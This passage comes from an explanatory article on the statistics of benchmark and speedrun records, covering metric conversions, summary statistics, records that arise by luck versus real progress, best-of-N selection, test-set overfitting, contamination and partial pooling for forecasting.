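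Some metrics run from 0 to 100 without being proportions. BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, measures overlap with a reference translation, so a BLEU of 30 doesn't mean that 30% of anything was correct. The formula still produces a number for such scores, but the argument about odds doesn't apply to them.

### Ranks and win rates

An analyst can avoid choosing a unit by keeping only the order of the results. A rank is a system's position among all systems on a benchmark, and a win rate is the share of its comparisons with other systems that it wins. Both work with any metric, as long as it is clear whether higher or lower is better.

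*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends a measure called the probability of improvement, which is the chance that one algorithm beats another on a randomly chosen task. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, one algorithm had only a 40–50% chance of beating a method it had supposedly improved on. The measure is good for checking a claim that one algorithm is better than another, but an algorithm that is 1% better on every task gets the same result as one that is 100% better.

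Ranks can't measure progress in a series of records. Each record beat every earlier result, so its rank when it was set is always 1 and its win rate against earlier results is always 100%.

### How two benchmarks can change places

Suppose benchmark A has four options per question and its record rises from 30% to 45%. Benchmark B requires free-form answers, which nobody can guess, and its record rises from 80% to 90%.

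| Conversion | Improvement on A | Improvement on B | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 15 | 10 | A |
| Log ratio of error rates | 0.24 | 0.69 | B |
| Log-odds | 0.65 | 0.81 | B |
| Log-odds after correction for guessing | 1.63 | 0.81 | A |
| Relative improvement | 1 | 1 | Tie |

The gain on A is larger in percentage points, but the gain on B is larger in log-odds because B is closer to 100%. After correcting for guessing, the gain on A is again larger in log-odds, because 30% on a four-option test is barely better than the 25% expected by chance. The corrected accuracy on A rises from 7% to 27%, which is a large change in odds.

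For these two benchmarks the corrected log-odds are the most defensible choice, because they account for the score expected from guessing and the measures in the other rows do not. But the result is sensitive to small differences in scores close to chance. If the first score on A had been 27% instead of 30%, the corrected improvement would have been 2.59 instead of 1.63. Scores close to the ceiling cause the same problem, and an analyst may do better to leave out scores close to chance.

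### Summarising many tasks

Once the scores share a scale, researchers usually reduce them to one number per system. The table shows the results for eight invented human-normalised scores: 1, 2, 20, 40, 100, 160, 400 and 7,000. The last two columns show the results if only the highest score doubles, to 14,000, and if only the lowest doubles, to 2.

| Summary | Result | Highest doubles | Lowest doubles |
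|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 965 | 1,840 | 966 |
| Median (midpoint of the ordered scores) | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Interquartile mean (mean of the middle half) | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Geometric mean (eighth root of the product) | 54 | 59 | 59 |
| Optimality gap (average shortfall from 100) | 42 | 42 | 42 |

A single game can dominate the mean. Toromanoff and colleagues report that the world records average 99,300% of the usual human baseline. The 54 games in their table that have both scores give the same mean, and Video Pinball alone accounts for 85% of it. Without that game, the mean falls to about 14,700%.

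The median has the opposite weakness, because a system could score zero on nearly half the games without changing it. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean as a compromise. They pool the scores from all training runs on all tasks, discard the top and bottom quarters, and average the rest. This uses more of the data than the median, so it varies less when there are only a few runs. They also suggest reporting the optimality gap, which measures how far scores fall short of human level and is useful when exceeding that level doesn't matter. On 55 Atari games, they found that the ranking of the algorithms depended on which summary statistic was used.

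Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the interquartile mean's confidence interval (the range of plausible values for the true figure) one of the field's most popular measures of uncertainty. They object that researchers who report it often neglect how much individual runs differ on a single task. Adding runs narrows the interval but doesn't reduce the spread between runs. In one of their experiments, 30% of the runs failed to learn to swing up a pendulum.

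Other recent benchmarks summarise scores differently. *ARC-AGI-3* takes a plain mean across its environments. None can score above 100%, which limits how much one high score can raise the mean. Ying and colleagues chose the geometric mean because scores on their games are heavily skewed. It gives equal weight to equal ratios, so doubling the lowest score has the same effect as doubling the highest.

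A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, however, so researchers have to replace zeros with a number they pick, and for weak models that choice can greatly change the result. Ying and colleagues raise every score below 1% of the human median to 1%. Models fell below that level on 30–40% of the games, and the best model's overall score was 8.5%. If a model's actual scores on all those games were 0.1% or lower, a floor of 0.1% would have cut its overall score by a factor of two to two and a half.

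Performance profiles show the whole distribution of scores instead of a single number. In the version that Agarwal and colleagues recommend, a curve shows the share of runs that score above each possible threshold. For the eight scores in the table, the curve is at 50% for a threshold of 50 and at 37.5% for a threshold of 100. If one system's curve is above another's everywhere, that system is better by any reasonable summary. Often the curves cross, as they did on Atari, where the algorithm IQN seemed better than Rainbow at thresholds of 200% of human level and above, and worse at lower thresholds.

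In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) use another kind of profile, based on how long each algorithm takes to train a model to a target score. They divide each algorithm's time on a task by the fastest time on that task, and the profile shows the share of tasks on which this ratio stays below each threshold. If algorithm X takes 100 minutes and Y takes 150, their ratios are 1 and 1.5. If a new algorithm then takes 50 minutes, their ratios become 2 and 3, although neither X nor Y has changed. Relative improvement has the same defect. Dahl and colleagues therefore advise against using these scores to track progress from year to year, and suggest the geometric mean of the best entry's raw training times instead.

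These summaries also have a drawback for studying records. A system can set a record on a hard game without changing the median or the interquartile mean, and it can raise the mean a great deal through one easy game. Converting each benchmark separately and keeping the results as separate series preserves more information.

### The metrics that Erdil and Sevilla kept

Erdil and Sevilla put 318 differently named metrics on one scale by expressing them all as error rates and measuring each improvement in log-odds. Their machine learning data contain only metrics based on accuracy, precision or error that lie between 0% and 100%, which excludes game scores.

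This was a sensible way to get a consistent dataset, but the machine learning results leave out Atari scores, training times and other measures without an upper limit, which are the hardest to put on one scale. The formula also doesn't correct for guessing or for ceilings below 100%, so it probably understates early progress on multiple-choice tests and late progress on tests with faulty questions.

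The diminishing returns they found were also measured in log-odds. If an error rate falls from 20% to 10%, 5% and 2.5%, the improvements in percentage points are 10, 5 and 2.5. In log-odds they are nearly steady, at 0.81, 0.75 and 0.72. Improvements that shrink in log-odds on a benchmark where accuracy is above 50% must therefore shrink even faster in percentage points.

| Metric type | Suitable conversion | Main risk |
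|---|---|---|
| Points in a game | Human-normalised score; log ratio after subtracting the random score if values differ by orders of magnitude | The human barely beats random play, or the reference scores are disputed |
| Time or number of actions | Log ratio | The lowest possible value is well above zero, or some systems never finish |
| Accuracy or error rate, free-form answers | Log-odds | Faulty questions put the ceiling below 100% |
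| Accuracy, multiple choice | Correction for guessing, then log-odds | Scores close to chance produce huge improvements |
| Number of items classified correctly | Division by the total, then log-odds | The last few items dominate |
| Bounded score that is not a proportion, such as BLEU | Rescaling between a known floor and ceiling | Equal steps may not be equal progress |
| Any metric, to find the biggest steps in one finished history | Relative improvement | Totals are always one, and a new record changes the old values |
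| Any metric, to compare systems at one moment | Rank or win rate | The size of the difference is lost |

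## When does a new record show real progress?

A record can be broken without any real progress, because as long as people keep trying and their results vary, a lucky result will eventually beat all the earlier ones. Before fitting a trend to a series of records, an analyst should therefore ask what the series would look like without progress.

Records can occur by chance even when nothing is improving. *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* (Glick, 1978) examines 65 years of monthly rain and snow totals for Vancouver. If the years differ only by chance, a 65-year series should contain 4.76 records on average. Glick counted the record highs and record lows for each of the twelve months, reading each series both forwards and backwards, and the 48 counts averaged 4.77. Glick also recounts that the statisticians Foster and Stuart found records to be much more common in British athletics, where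 average performance had been rising for decades, than in Oxford's rainfall.

Counting records is a weak test when there are only a few results. The invented leaderboard had eight results, in the order 60, 57, 70, 69, 76, 74, 80 and 78, and four of them were records. Eight equally good systems would produce four or more records 23% of the time, so the count is little evidence of progress. The full leaderboard gives much stronger evidence, which an analyst loses by keeping only the records. The earlier system beat the later one in only four of the 28 pairs, and eight equally good systems would produce four or fewer such pairs only 0.7% of the time.

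### How long should the next record take?

The repeated-sampling model treats every attempt as an independent draw from one fixed distribution, so the waits between records grow by a factor of about e (2.718) each time. Erdil and Sevilla explain intuitively why the waits grow. If the record is at the edge of the top 10% of possible results, beating it takes ten attempts on average. The new record will be somewhere in that top 10%, on average at the edge of the top 5%, so the next one takes about 20 attempts.

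In the long run, the waits grow by a factor of e from one record to the next, rather than 2, because some new records go far beyond the old one and the waits after those are very long. The factor is e because growth that multiplies from one record to the next depends on the average of the logarithm.

The theorem says that if attempt number Nᵢ sets the i-th record, then Nᵢ^(1/i) approaches e as i grows. A short version of the proof goes like this:

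1. Only the order of the results matters, so the shape of the distribution makes no difference (provided there are no ties).
2. Suppose attempt N sets a record. It survives the next m attempts if the best of all N + m attempts is among the first N. Every position is equally likely, so the chance is N/(N + m).
3. The next record therefore comes later than attempt rN with a chance of about 1/r. This means that the logarithm of the ratio between successive record times averages 1.
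4. The ratios are almost independent of one another. After i records, ln Nᵢ is therefore close to i, with a typical error that grows only like √i. Dividing by i gives a limit of 1, and so Nᵢ^(1/i) approaches e.

Individual waits vary widely. A record set on attempt 100 has a 50% chance of lasting another 100 attempts and a 10% chance of lasting another 900. The average wait is infinite, as *Records in stochastic processes* points out, because extremely long waits are just common enough to dominate it. The factor of e is therefore no use for predicting a single wait.

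Luck alone produces new records less and less often as attempts accumulate. If scores differed only by chance, it would take about 675,000 attempts to expect 14 records, the most on any benchmark in Erdil and Sevilla's data.

### A constant rate fails, and a free rate fits anything

If researchers made the same number of attempts every month, each wait between records would also be e times as long as the previous one in calendar time. A benchmark with 14 records has 13 waits, so the last should be around e^12, or 163,000, times as long as the first. If the first wait was one day, the last would be about 446 years.

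Erdil and Sevilla found nothing like this in either speedrunning or machine learning. The gaps between records were roughly constant or, at most, grew slowly and linearly. They did not test this formally because they thought inspecting the series was enough, and for the long series it surely is. A benchmark with only four records is harder to judge. Under that pattern, the last of its three gaps should be about seven times the first, but gaps vary so much that a long first one could hide the growth.

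Other fields give a similar result. Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues (2017), in *On the Records*, collected 171 series from sport, games, technology and biology, each with at least ten new records. Independent draws from a fixed distribution matched almost none of them. (The 15 authors chose the topic, did the analysis and wrote the paper in 72 hours, so it is best read as a quick survey.)

The obvious fix is to let the number of attempts grow. If it grows exponentially, the waits between records stop getting longer. Erdil and Sevilla discuss a version by the economist Charles Jones, in which each attempt combines known recipes. N recipes have 2^N combinations, so each new recipe doubles the number of possible attempts.

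Berdahl and colleagues tested whether the waits between records had the pattern that exponential growth in attempts would produce. They rejected that pattern for about 35% of the series. For the rest, they inferred growth rates of at most 0.8%, which they thought too low for growth in participation to be the whole explanation. Failing to reject the pattern is also only weak evidence for it, since some series had only about ten waits to test.

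Erdil and Sevilla object to the repair because the model can fit any series of records if the analyst can choose both the distribution and the number of attempts at each date. In the invented leaderboard, for example, the records were 60, 70, 76 and 80, with gaps of 8, 4 and 29 months between them. These could be the best of 1, 3, 8 and 20 attempts drawn from the same distribution, with two attempts made in the first 8 months, five in the next 4 and twelve in the last 29. The distribution would have to make 60, 70, 76 and 80 the typical best scores for those numbers of attempts. Such a distribution exists, and the same method works for any other rising scores and dates.

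If nobody has measured the rate of attempts, a model that predicts records from that rate can be adjusted to fit them, so a good fit is not evidence for the model. With an independent count of attempts, the model's predictions could turn out wrong, so a good fit is informative. Medford and Vaupel had such a count for human lifespans, from a list of verified deaths. Benchmark researchers lack one because they have no list of everyone who tried to set a record.

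The sizes of the improvements aren't enough to distinguish luck from real learning either, because both can produce shrinking improvements. Erdil and Sevilla show that if the logarithms of speedrun times were draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve that statisticians often use for extreme values), improvements would shrink in inverse proportion to the record index. Their speedrunning data come close to this pattern. The main evidence against pure luck is therefore the timing of the records.

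### What a little real improvement does

In the 1980s, Ballerini and Resnick modelled steady improvement by giving attempt n the result Yₙ + cn, where Yₙ is luck and c is the improvement per attempt. They proved that if the luck has a finite average, the chance that attempt n sets a record settles at a constant above zero, whereas without improvement it keeps falling as 1/n.

*Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend* (Franke, Wergen and Krug, 2010) gives the exact chance that attempt n sets a record, if the luck follows a Gumbel distribution, as (1 − e^(−c))/(1 − e^(−nc)). The table uses c = 0.1 and a Gumbel distribution of scale 1, so each attempt is on average better than the last by only 8% of the standard deviation of the luck.

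| Attempt | Chance of a record, no improvement | Chance of a record, slight improvement | Expected records so far, no improvement | Expected records so far, slight improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 15% | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1% | 9.5% | 5.2 | 12.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 7.5 | 97.9 |

With this slight improvement, the expected number of records reaches 14 after about 118 attempts instead of 675,000, so modest progress is a much better explanation than luck for a benchmark with 14 records. Over the first ten attempts, however, progress and luck are almost indistinguishable, and many benchmarks never get far beyond ten attempts.

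The model works well for temperatures, where the number of attempts is known because each calendar date comes once a year. *Records in stochastic processes* reports that 202 European weather stations had around 40% more heat records between 1975 and 2005 than would be expected in a stable climate, in good agreement with the model.

When the number of attempts is unknown, it is hard to tell improving ability from growing participation, since both keep producing new records. Berdahl and colleagues suggest checking whether records cluster. In their account, a record makes another more likely if average ability is rising, and less likely if the spread of results is widening, as it can when more people take part. But when Franke and colleagues simulated rising averages with several distributions, records made further records less likely. So even the direction of the effect is uncertain, and measuring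 it would require the results of attempts that did not set records.

### How sports statisticians separate luck from ability

Sports statisticians rarely know the number of attempts either. Many of them use the best result of each year instead, whether or not it was a record. Gembris, Taylor and Suter (2007), in *Evolution of Athletic Records*, took the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the annual bests in a reference period and calculated the best result to expect over the next N years if ability stayed the same. For bell-shaped data and up to 100 years, their approximation is

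μ + σ(0.818 + 0.574 ln ln N + 0.349 (ln ln N)²)

Over 12 years, luck alone is expected to make the best result 1.63 standard deviations better than the earlier average. For events where lower is better, this amount is subtracted from that average. In the men's 100 metres at the German championships, the annual bests from 1973 to 1984 averaged 10.35 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.12, so the forecast for the best time from 1985 to 1996 was 10.15 seconds. The actual best was 10.16, about what would be expected from luck alone. In the 110-metre hurdles, the forecast was 13.58 seconds, give or take 0.11, and the actual best was 13.05, which is very hard to put down to luck.

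Of the 22 German events, only four clearly beat the forecast: the hurdles, the discus and two walking races. Among 19 events worldwide, 11 fell more than two standard deviations from the forecast for 1990–1999. Nine were better than expected, while the discus and hammer were worse. A standing record can hide such a decline because it remains in place when later results are worse. *Records in stochastic processes* connects the lack of records in throwing events with the time when drug tests began to detect anabolic steroids.

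Gembris and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier one that used only record-breaking results and badly underestimated later progress in distance running. Applying their method to a benchmark would require about ten years of annual bests under stable conditions. Many benchmarks are replaced sooner, and the number of systems tested on them can change severalfold in a year or two.

A record series can miss changes among the competitors behind the leaders. Berdahl and colleagues report that the New York City Marathon's course record fell by 15% in the first five years and by only another 5% over the next 40. Over those 40 years, the finishing times of the top 100 runners first bunched together, in the early 1980s, and then spread out again, with a slower average. The leaders were then no longer typical of the runners behind them, which the course record alone did not show.

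The same runners also competed year after year, so the races were not independent draws. In some events a few people set nearly all the records, as in the women's pole vault, where four athletes set 48 of 55. Successive models from the same few AI developers are probably not independent either, since each one builds on the last.

### Forecasting from records when the failures are missing

Smith's 1988 model combines a trend in ability with random variation around it. *When might we see a marathon world record of less than two hours?* (Significance, 2014) applied the model to the men's marathon, with a straight-line trend in speed and Gumbel-distributed annual bests. For a year without a world record, the model uses only the fact that the year's best did not beat the existing record, which statisticians call a censored observation. Including these years matters because a series of records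 has a trend even when the process behind it has none, as Adam and Tawn point out in *Modelling record times in sport with extreme value methods* (2016).

Significance used 27 years of data, including ten world records, to forecast that the typical annual best marathon time would drop below two hours between 2030 and 2037, and that the world record might do so a few years earlier. City AM's *Josh Kerr took the mile record* (2026) reports that Sebastian Sawe ran the first competitive marathon under two hours in London in 2026. This is earlier than the central forecast, but one exceptional run doesn't show that the typical annual best has dropped below two hours. The model fitted only three parameters to the 27 years of data, which is far more data per parameter than most benchmarks could provide.

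A Bayesian model by Sevilla and Lindbloom, which Erdil and Sevilla mention as a forerunner of their work, uses only the record at each date. Suppose there is one attempt per period. Let f(x) be the probability density of a result x and F(x) the probability that an attempt scores x or less. A period with a new record r contributes f(r) to the likelihood, because the attempt scored exactly r. A period in which the record stays at r contributes F(r), because it is known only that the attempt didn't beat r. The likelihood of the whole series is the product of these terms. The analyst combines this likelihood with prior beliefs about the distribution and simulates future attempts.

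An analyst doesn't need to see the failed attempts to interpret a record, but does need to know how many there were. Suppose the record is 76% and the systems' ability follows one of two bell curves, centred on 65% or 70%, both with a standard deviation of 8 points. The chance that an attempt fails to beat the record is 0.92 under the first curve and 0.77 under the second. One failed attempt therefore barely favours the lower curve, but twenty favour it by a factor of 29. If a record stands for 29 months and the analyst doesn't know whether one team or twenty tried to beat it, they can't tell how strongly the evidence favours the lower curve.

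The basic model also leaves out improvement over time, although the method can include it. *Parametric likelihood inference for record breaking problems* (1993) describes calculations for observations that depend on one another and whose average shifts, using Olympic high jumping as the example. Each such addition requires more data to estimate. Erdil and Sevilla also worry that the Bayesian model assumes the raw records follow a Gumbel distribution. Their own results suggest that the logarithms of the records do instead, and they think this could change the model's forecasts significantly.

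### The noise in one score

Luck affects a benchmark score both because some attempts turn out better than others and because the test is only a sample of the questions it could have contained. For a proportion p measured on n questions, the standard error from this sampling is √(p(1 − p)/n). A score of 90% on 500 questions has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 87.4% to 92.6%.

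Now suppose a new system scores 91% on the same test. If the two systems had taken separate tests, the standard error of the difference would be 1.9 points, and a one-point gain would be weak evidence of progress. But they answered the same questions, so those that both got right or both got wrong don't affect the difference. If the new system fixed five mistakes and made no new ones, its gain is 2.2 standard errors. If it fixed 15 and made ten new ones, the gain is the same size but only one standard error. To tell these cases apart, the analyst needs each system's result on every question, but leaderboards usually give only the totals.

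When only total scores are available, one precaution is to require a new record to beat the last one by a clear margin. *Records in stochastic processes* calls such records δ-records. If the invented leaderboard had 500 questions and the margin were two standard errors for separate tests, the steps from 60% to 70% and from 70% to 76% would count. The step from 76% to 80% would not, because the margin there is 5.2 points. This rule misses real but small gains until together they exceed the margin.

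### Picking the best of many runs

Developers often run a system several times, or train several versions, and report the best score. Even if the versions are equally good, the best score is likely to exceed their true accuracy. The formula that Gembris and colleagues used for the best of N years also gives the expected excess for the best of N versions. The table assumes that the versions have a true accuracy of 90% on 500 questions and that the chance variation in their scores is independent.

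| Versions tried | Expected excess (standard errors) | Expected excess (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

In practice the excess is smaller, because versions of one system tend to fail on the same questions. But picking the best version can still create false records and hide real progress. If the best of ten equally accurate versions sets a record of 92.1%, a better system with a true accuracy of 91.5% has only about a one in three chance of beating it.

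The row for 27 versions matches a real case. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers, before it released Llama 4. The variants probably differed in quality, so part of the best one's lead would have been real. But a record set by the best of 27 private variants isn't comparable to one set by a single public entry, and the leaderboard doesn't show which kind a record is.

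Test conditions can affect a score much more than selection does. A model with a 50% chance of solving each task on each try scores 50% if it gets one try per task, and 94% if it gets four and any success counts. More time, better tools or a better prompt can also raise a score without any change to the model. Such a gain may well be progress for someone who wants to know what the whole system can do, but not for someone who wants to know how much the models have improved.

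Researchers often report weak scores for older methods, as Ritzert found in graph learning, so some apparent gains may come from badly run comparisons. A record series avoids this if it uses each method's best published score, but that makes its records even more likely to come from lucky runs.

### Repeated tuning to one test set

Developers who see their score after every submission can gradually fit a system to the test, even if they never see the answers. In an extreme case, a developer could submit 1,000 sets of random answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Most sets will score slightly above or below 50%. The developer could then reverse the answers in every set that scored below 50% and answer each question by majority vote across all 1,000 sets. The result should score about 60% on this test and 50% on any other.

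Blum and Hardt (2015) designed the Ladder, a rule for running a leaderboard, to limit overfitting to the test set through repeated submissions. When a team submits a system, the leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. It also rounds the scores it shows. A team learns almost nothing about the test set from random submissions, because nearly all of them return the same score.

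Blum and Hardt proved that, with the Ladder, the gap between the displayed best score and the true one is at most proportional to (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n test questions. The number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm, so going from a thousand submissions to a million barely changes the limit. But the limit is loose. For 10,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, the expression comes to 0.12, or 12 points, before any constant factor. The Ladder therefore protects against the worst abuse, but its guarantee can't confirm a record that beats the last by one point.

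### Contamination, and what happens on fresh questions

A language model's training data may also contain the test questions or their answers. Suppose a model gets 80% of new questions right, and every question that was in its training data. If 10% of the test was in its training data, it scores 82%. If two later models are no better on new questions, but their training data contained 20% and 30% of the test, they score 84% and 86%, setting two new records without any real progress.

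Some of SWE-bench Verified's checks were faulty, and its problems had also leaked. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the test had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. If 10% of the checks reject every correct solution except the original one, a system that solves every problem in its own way scores 90%. A system that has seen the original solutions can score higher by reproducing them, so the last few records may reflect memory more than skill.

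The best way to find out how much of a record series comes from tuning to the test set is to run old systems on newly collected data. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, following the original image-collection procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new images was 11 to 14 percentage points lower, but the ranking of the models stayed nearly the same, and gains on the old test corresponded to even larger gains on the new one. If years of tuning had produced the records, the later models should have lost their advantage. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to the new images being slightly harder. The order of the ImageNet records was therefore mostly right, even though the scores themselves didn't carry over to the new images.

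Evidence from ImageNet doesn't settle the question for language models, because they learn from text collected across the web, which may include the answers. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote new school arithmetic problems to match a popular benchmark, GSM8K. Some families of models did several points worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones, but many of the frontier models did about equally well on both. Frontier models set most of the records, so memorisation probably didn't inflate the GSM8K records much. This result is less reassuring for SWE-bench Verified, where the contamination affected frontier models too.

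## How can many short histories be analysed together?

Even when every record reflects real progress, three or four improvements are too few to fit a reliable trend. An analyst with hundreds of short series can fit each series alone, fit one curve to all of them, or pool them partially. Partial pooling gives each series its own curve but pulls that curve towards the average, most strongly when the series is short.

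The invented leaderboard illustrates how much the choice matters. Its record rises from 60% to 70%, 76% and then 80%, which are improvements of 0.44, 0.31 and 0.23 in log-odds. A power law fitted to these three improvements alone predicts a next record of 83.0%. The average curve that Erdil and Sevilla estimated for machine learning benchmarks predicts 81.5%, because improvements at the same record index are typically about half as large on other benchmarks. Partial pooling predicts 81.9%.

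### Each series alone, or one curve for all

Fitting each series separately avoids assuming that benchmarks resemble one another, but it leaves very little data for each fit. If system C on the invented leaderboard had scored 68% instead of 70%, the exponent of the fitted power law would have changed from −0.58 to −0.30, roughly halving the apparent rate of slowdown.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits two four-parameter S-shaped curves and a straight line separately to the record on each of several language model benchmarks. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with seven data points, the AIC values are 25.9, 26.1 and 27.0. AIC combines closeness of fit with a penalty for extra parameters, and lower is better. These values are too close for the seven points to show whether progress on MMLU is levelling off. For HumanEval, a coding test, the best curve levels off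 at 104%, which is above the maximum score.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) also treats each benchmark separately, but it uses a simpler S-curve that has only two parameters and always stays between 0% and 100%. This requires assuming that scores on every benchmark can eventually reach 100%, which faulty questions may prevent.

Fitting one curve to all the series uses far more data than fitting each one separately, but it ignores any real differences between benchmarks. A benchmark whose records have always risen in large steps gets the same forecast as one whose records have risen in small ones.

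### How partial pooling works

Erdil and Sevilla pool partially, with a random effects model. For speedruns the equation is

log log(Rₜ / Rₜ₊₁) = α + β log t + ε

- Rₜ is the record time with record index t. The inner logarithm gives the size of the improvement as a log ratio, and the outer one turns power-law decay into a straight line.
- α sets the typical size of the first improvement, because log 1 is zero.
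- β is the slope. Doubling the record index multiplies the typical improvement by 2^β, so a slope of −1 halves it.
- ε is luck. It averages zero and has the same variance, s, in every series.

Each series has its own α and β. These are called random effects because the model treats them as draws from normal distributions, whose means and variances the analyst estimates from all the series together. Let v be the variance of α between series. If v were zero, every series would have the same α, as when one curve is fitted to all of them. If v were infinite, the other series would contain no information about a given series' α, so the analyst could estimate it just as well from that series alone.

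Suppose the series differ in α but share the same slope. The model compares a series with the common line and takes the average gap between them. It then gives that gap the weight

n·v / (n·v + s)

where n is the number of improvements. The formula comes from weighting two estimates by their precision, which is one divided by the variance. The series' own average has a variance of s/n because luck partly cancels out, so its precision is n/s. The precision of the overall average as a guide to any one series is 1/v. The series' share of the total precision is the formula above. *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (2021) gives a general version of this weighted average.

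In Erdil and Sevilla's fit to machine learning benchmarks, v is 0.203 and s is 1.16.

| Improvements | Weight on the series' own average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 6 | 51% |
| 12 | 68% |
| 50 | 90% |

The three improvements on the invented leaderboard are on average 2.1 times as large as the common line predicts. With a weight of 34%, the model expects the next one to be only 1.3 times the typical size. After twelve improvements with the same average gap, it would expect 1.6 times. (The weight applies to logarithms, so 34% of the gap doesn't mean 34% of the extra size.)

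The pull is this strong because single improvements vary so much. One standard deviation of chance variation multiplies or divides an improvement by 2.9. Averaging three improvements reduces that factor to 1.9, but the real differences between benchmarks amount to a factor of only 1.6. When a short series looks unusual, chance is therefore a more likely explanation than a real difference.

The weights are themselves uncertain. The standard error of v is 0.049, so the weight for three improvements could plausibly be from 22% to 44%. One long and unusual series can also make the overall average less certain. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (2009) describes this effect for a treatment tested at several sites. Adding data at one site, without changing its result, made it clearer that the sites really differed, which made the overall mean less certain.

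Partial pooling also makes forecasts worse for benchmarks that really are exceptional, because it pulls their estimates towards an average that doesn't apply to them. Including known differences between benchmarks in the model partly fixes this, since each series then moves towards the average for similar series. For example, multiple-choice and free-form tests could have separate averages, provided there are enough of each.

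### The test on speedruns

Erdil and Sevilla studied 25 speedrunning categories, which were all those with at least 50 records by October 2022 among the 100 most popular games on speedrun.com, a leaderboard site. Using a wider sample of 53 categories from the 1,000 most popular games didn't significantly change the results.

The double logarithm of the improvements, averaged across categories at each record index, fell close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the index. The spread between categories stayed about the same along the line. A line fitted to the first 50 records in each category has a slope of −0.93. On this line, the first improvement typically lowers the record by 8%, the tenth by 1% and the 49th by 0.2%.

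A slope so close to −1 leaves open whether the record will approach zero or a floor above it. If the slope is below −1, the improvements add up to a finite total and the record approaches a floor above zero. At −1 or above, the total grows without limit and the record approaches zero, though extremely slowly. No real game takes zero seconds, so a slope of −0.93 can't hold forever, but Erdil and Sevilla conclude that they can't tell from their data whether the typical speedrun is already approaching a floor.

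The slope also depends on which records the analyst uses. Fitted to only the first ten records, it is −1.30, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.51 to −1.08. This doesn't overlap with the interval for the first 50 records, which runs from −1.01 to −0.86. The early records exaggerated the slowdown, and a forecast from them would make the typical 49th improvement 0.08% instead of 0.22%. Pooling can't fix this, because it averages out the luck in individual series but not an error they share. This is a concern for benchmarks because nearly all their records are early ones.

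For the main test, Erdil and Sevilla fitted the random effects model to the first ten records in each category and forecast the remaining 1,481 improvements. They compared it with the zero-improvement baseline, a power law fitted to each category alone, and a moving average of past improvements that gives older ones less weight. The last two had an advantage because they could use every record before the one being forecast, while the random effects model used only the first ten. The moving average had a further advantage because Erdil and Sevilla chose its rate of decay with hindsight.

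The random effects model still had the lowest error. Its mean L1 error, the average size of its prediction errors, was 0.591%, compared with 0.768% for the baseline, 0.615% for the separate power laws and 0.678% for the moving average. Its lead over the baseline was much smaller on L2 error, which squares the prediction errors before averaging them (3.203% compared with 3.332%).

A few very large improvements explain the difference between the two measures. If L2 error is the root of the mean squared error, as is usual, the 250 improvements (out of 1,481) that followed records 10 to 19 account for about 86% of the baseline's squared error. Every model had trouble with the largest improvements. The model therefore forecasts ordinary progress better than the baseline, but it doesn't predict when a very large improvement will come.

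Erdil and Sevilla report that the model's advantage over the baseline is highly significant (p < 10⁻⁵), because the model did better on almost every forecast. They calculated this by resampling individual forecasts, but the forecasts come from only 25 categories and are unlikely to be independent, so the evidence is probably weaker than this p-value implies. The model's lead over the moving average was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

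### When pooling stops helping

Erdil and Sevilla repeated the test with different numbers of initial records. The table gives the mean L2 errors.

| Model | 3 records | 5 records | 10 records | 20 records | 30 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-improvement baseline | 3.546% | 3.314% | 3.332% | 1.346% | 1.357% |
| Random effects | 3.285% | 3.163% | 3.203% | 1.224% | 1.272% |
| Each category alone | 3.538% | 3.173% | 3.221% | 1.225% | 1.252% |
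| Moving average | 3.790% | 3.447% | 3.319% | 1.268% | 1.281% |

Results can only be compared fairly within a column, because each column covers a different set of improvements. Pooling helps most with three records, where its error is 7% lower than the baseline's, while fitting each category separately is barely more accurate than the baseline. With five records, the separate fits are almost as accurate as pooling, and with thirty they are slightly more accurate.

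Starting at three records instead of five adds 50 forecasts, made just after the third and fourth records, and these account for the poor result for separate fits. On those 50, the separate fits had a root mean squared error of about 9.5%, compared with 8.0% for forecasting no improvement. Three records contain two improvements, and a line with two parameters passes exactly through both, so any luck in them directly affects the forecast. Many machine learning benchmarks have about this many records.

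The separate fits' lead at thirty records is less informative because they used 59 records to forecast the 60th, while the random effects model used only the first thirty. A fairer comparison would refit the random effects model after every record, which might let it keep its advantage for longer.

None of these models handles trend breaks, in which a category that had been improving slowly suddenly speeds up. Erdil and Sevilla tried hidden Markov models, which let a series switch between unseen states such as slow and fast progress, but these did no better than the simple regression. Only a few of the 25 series had a visible break and none seemed to have two, so there was very little data for estimating how often breaks happen.

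### When will the next record come?

To forecast the record on a future date, Erdil and Sevilla added a model of the gaps between records:

log(Tₜ₊₁ − Tₜ) = ζ + γt + ε

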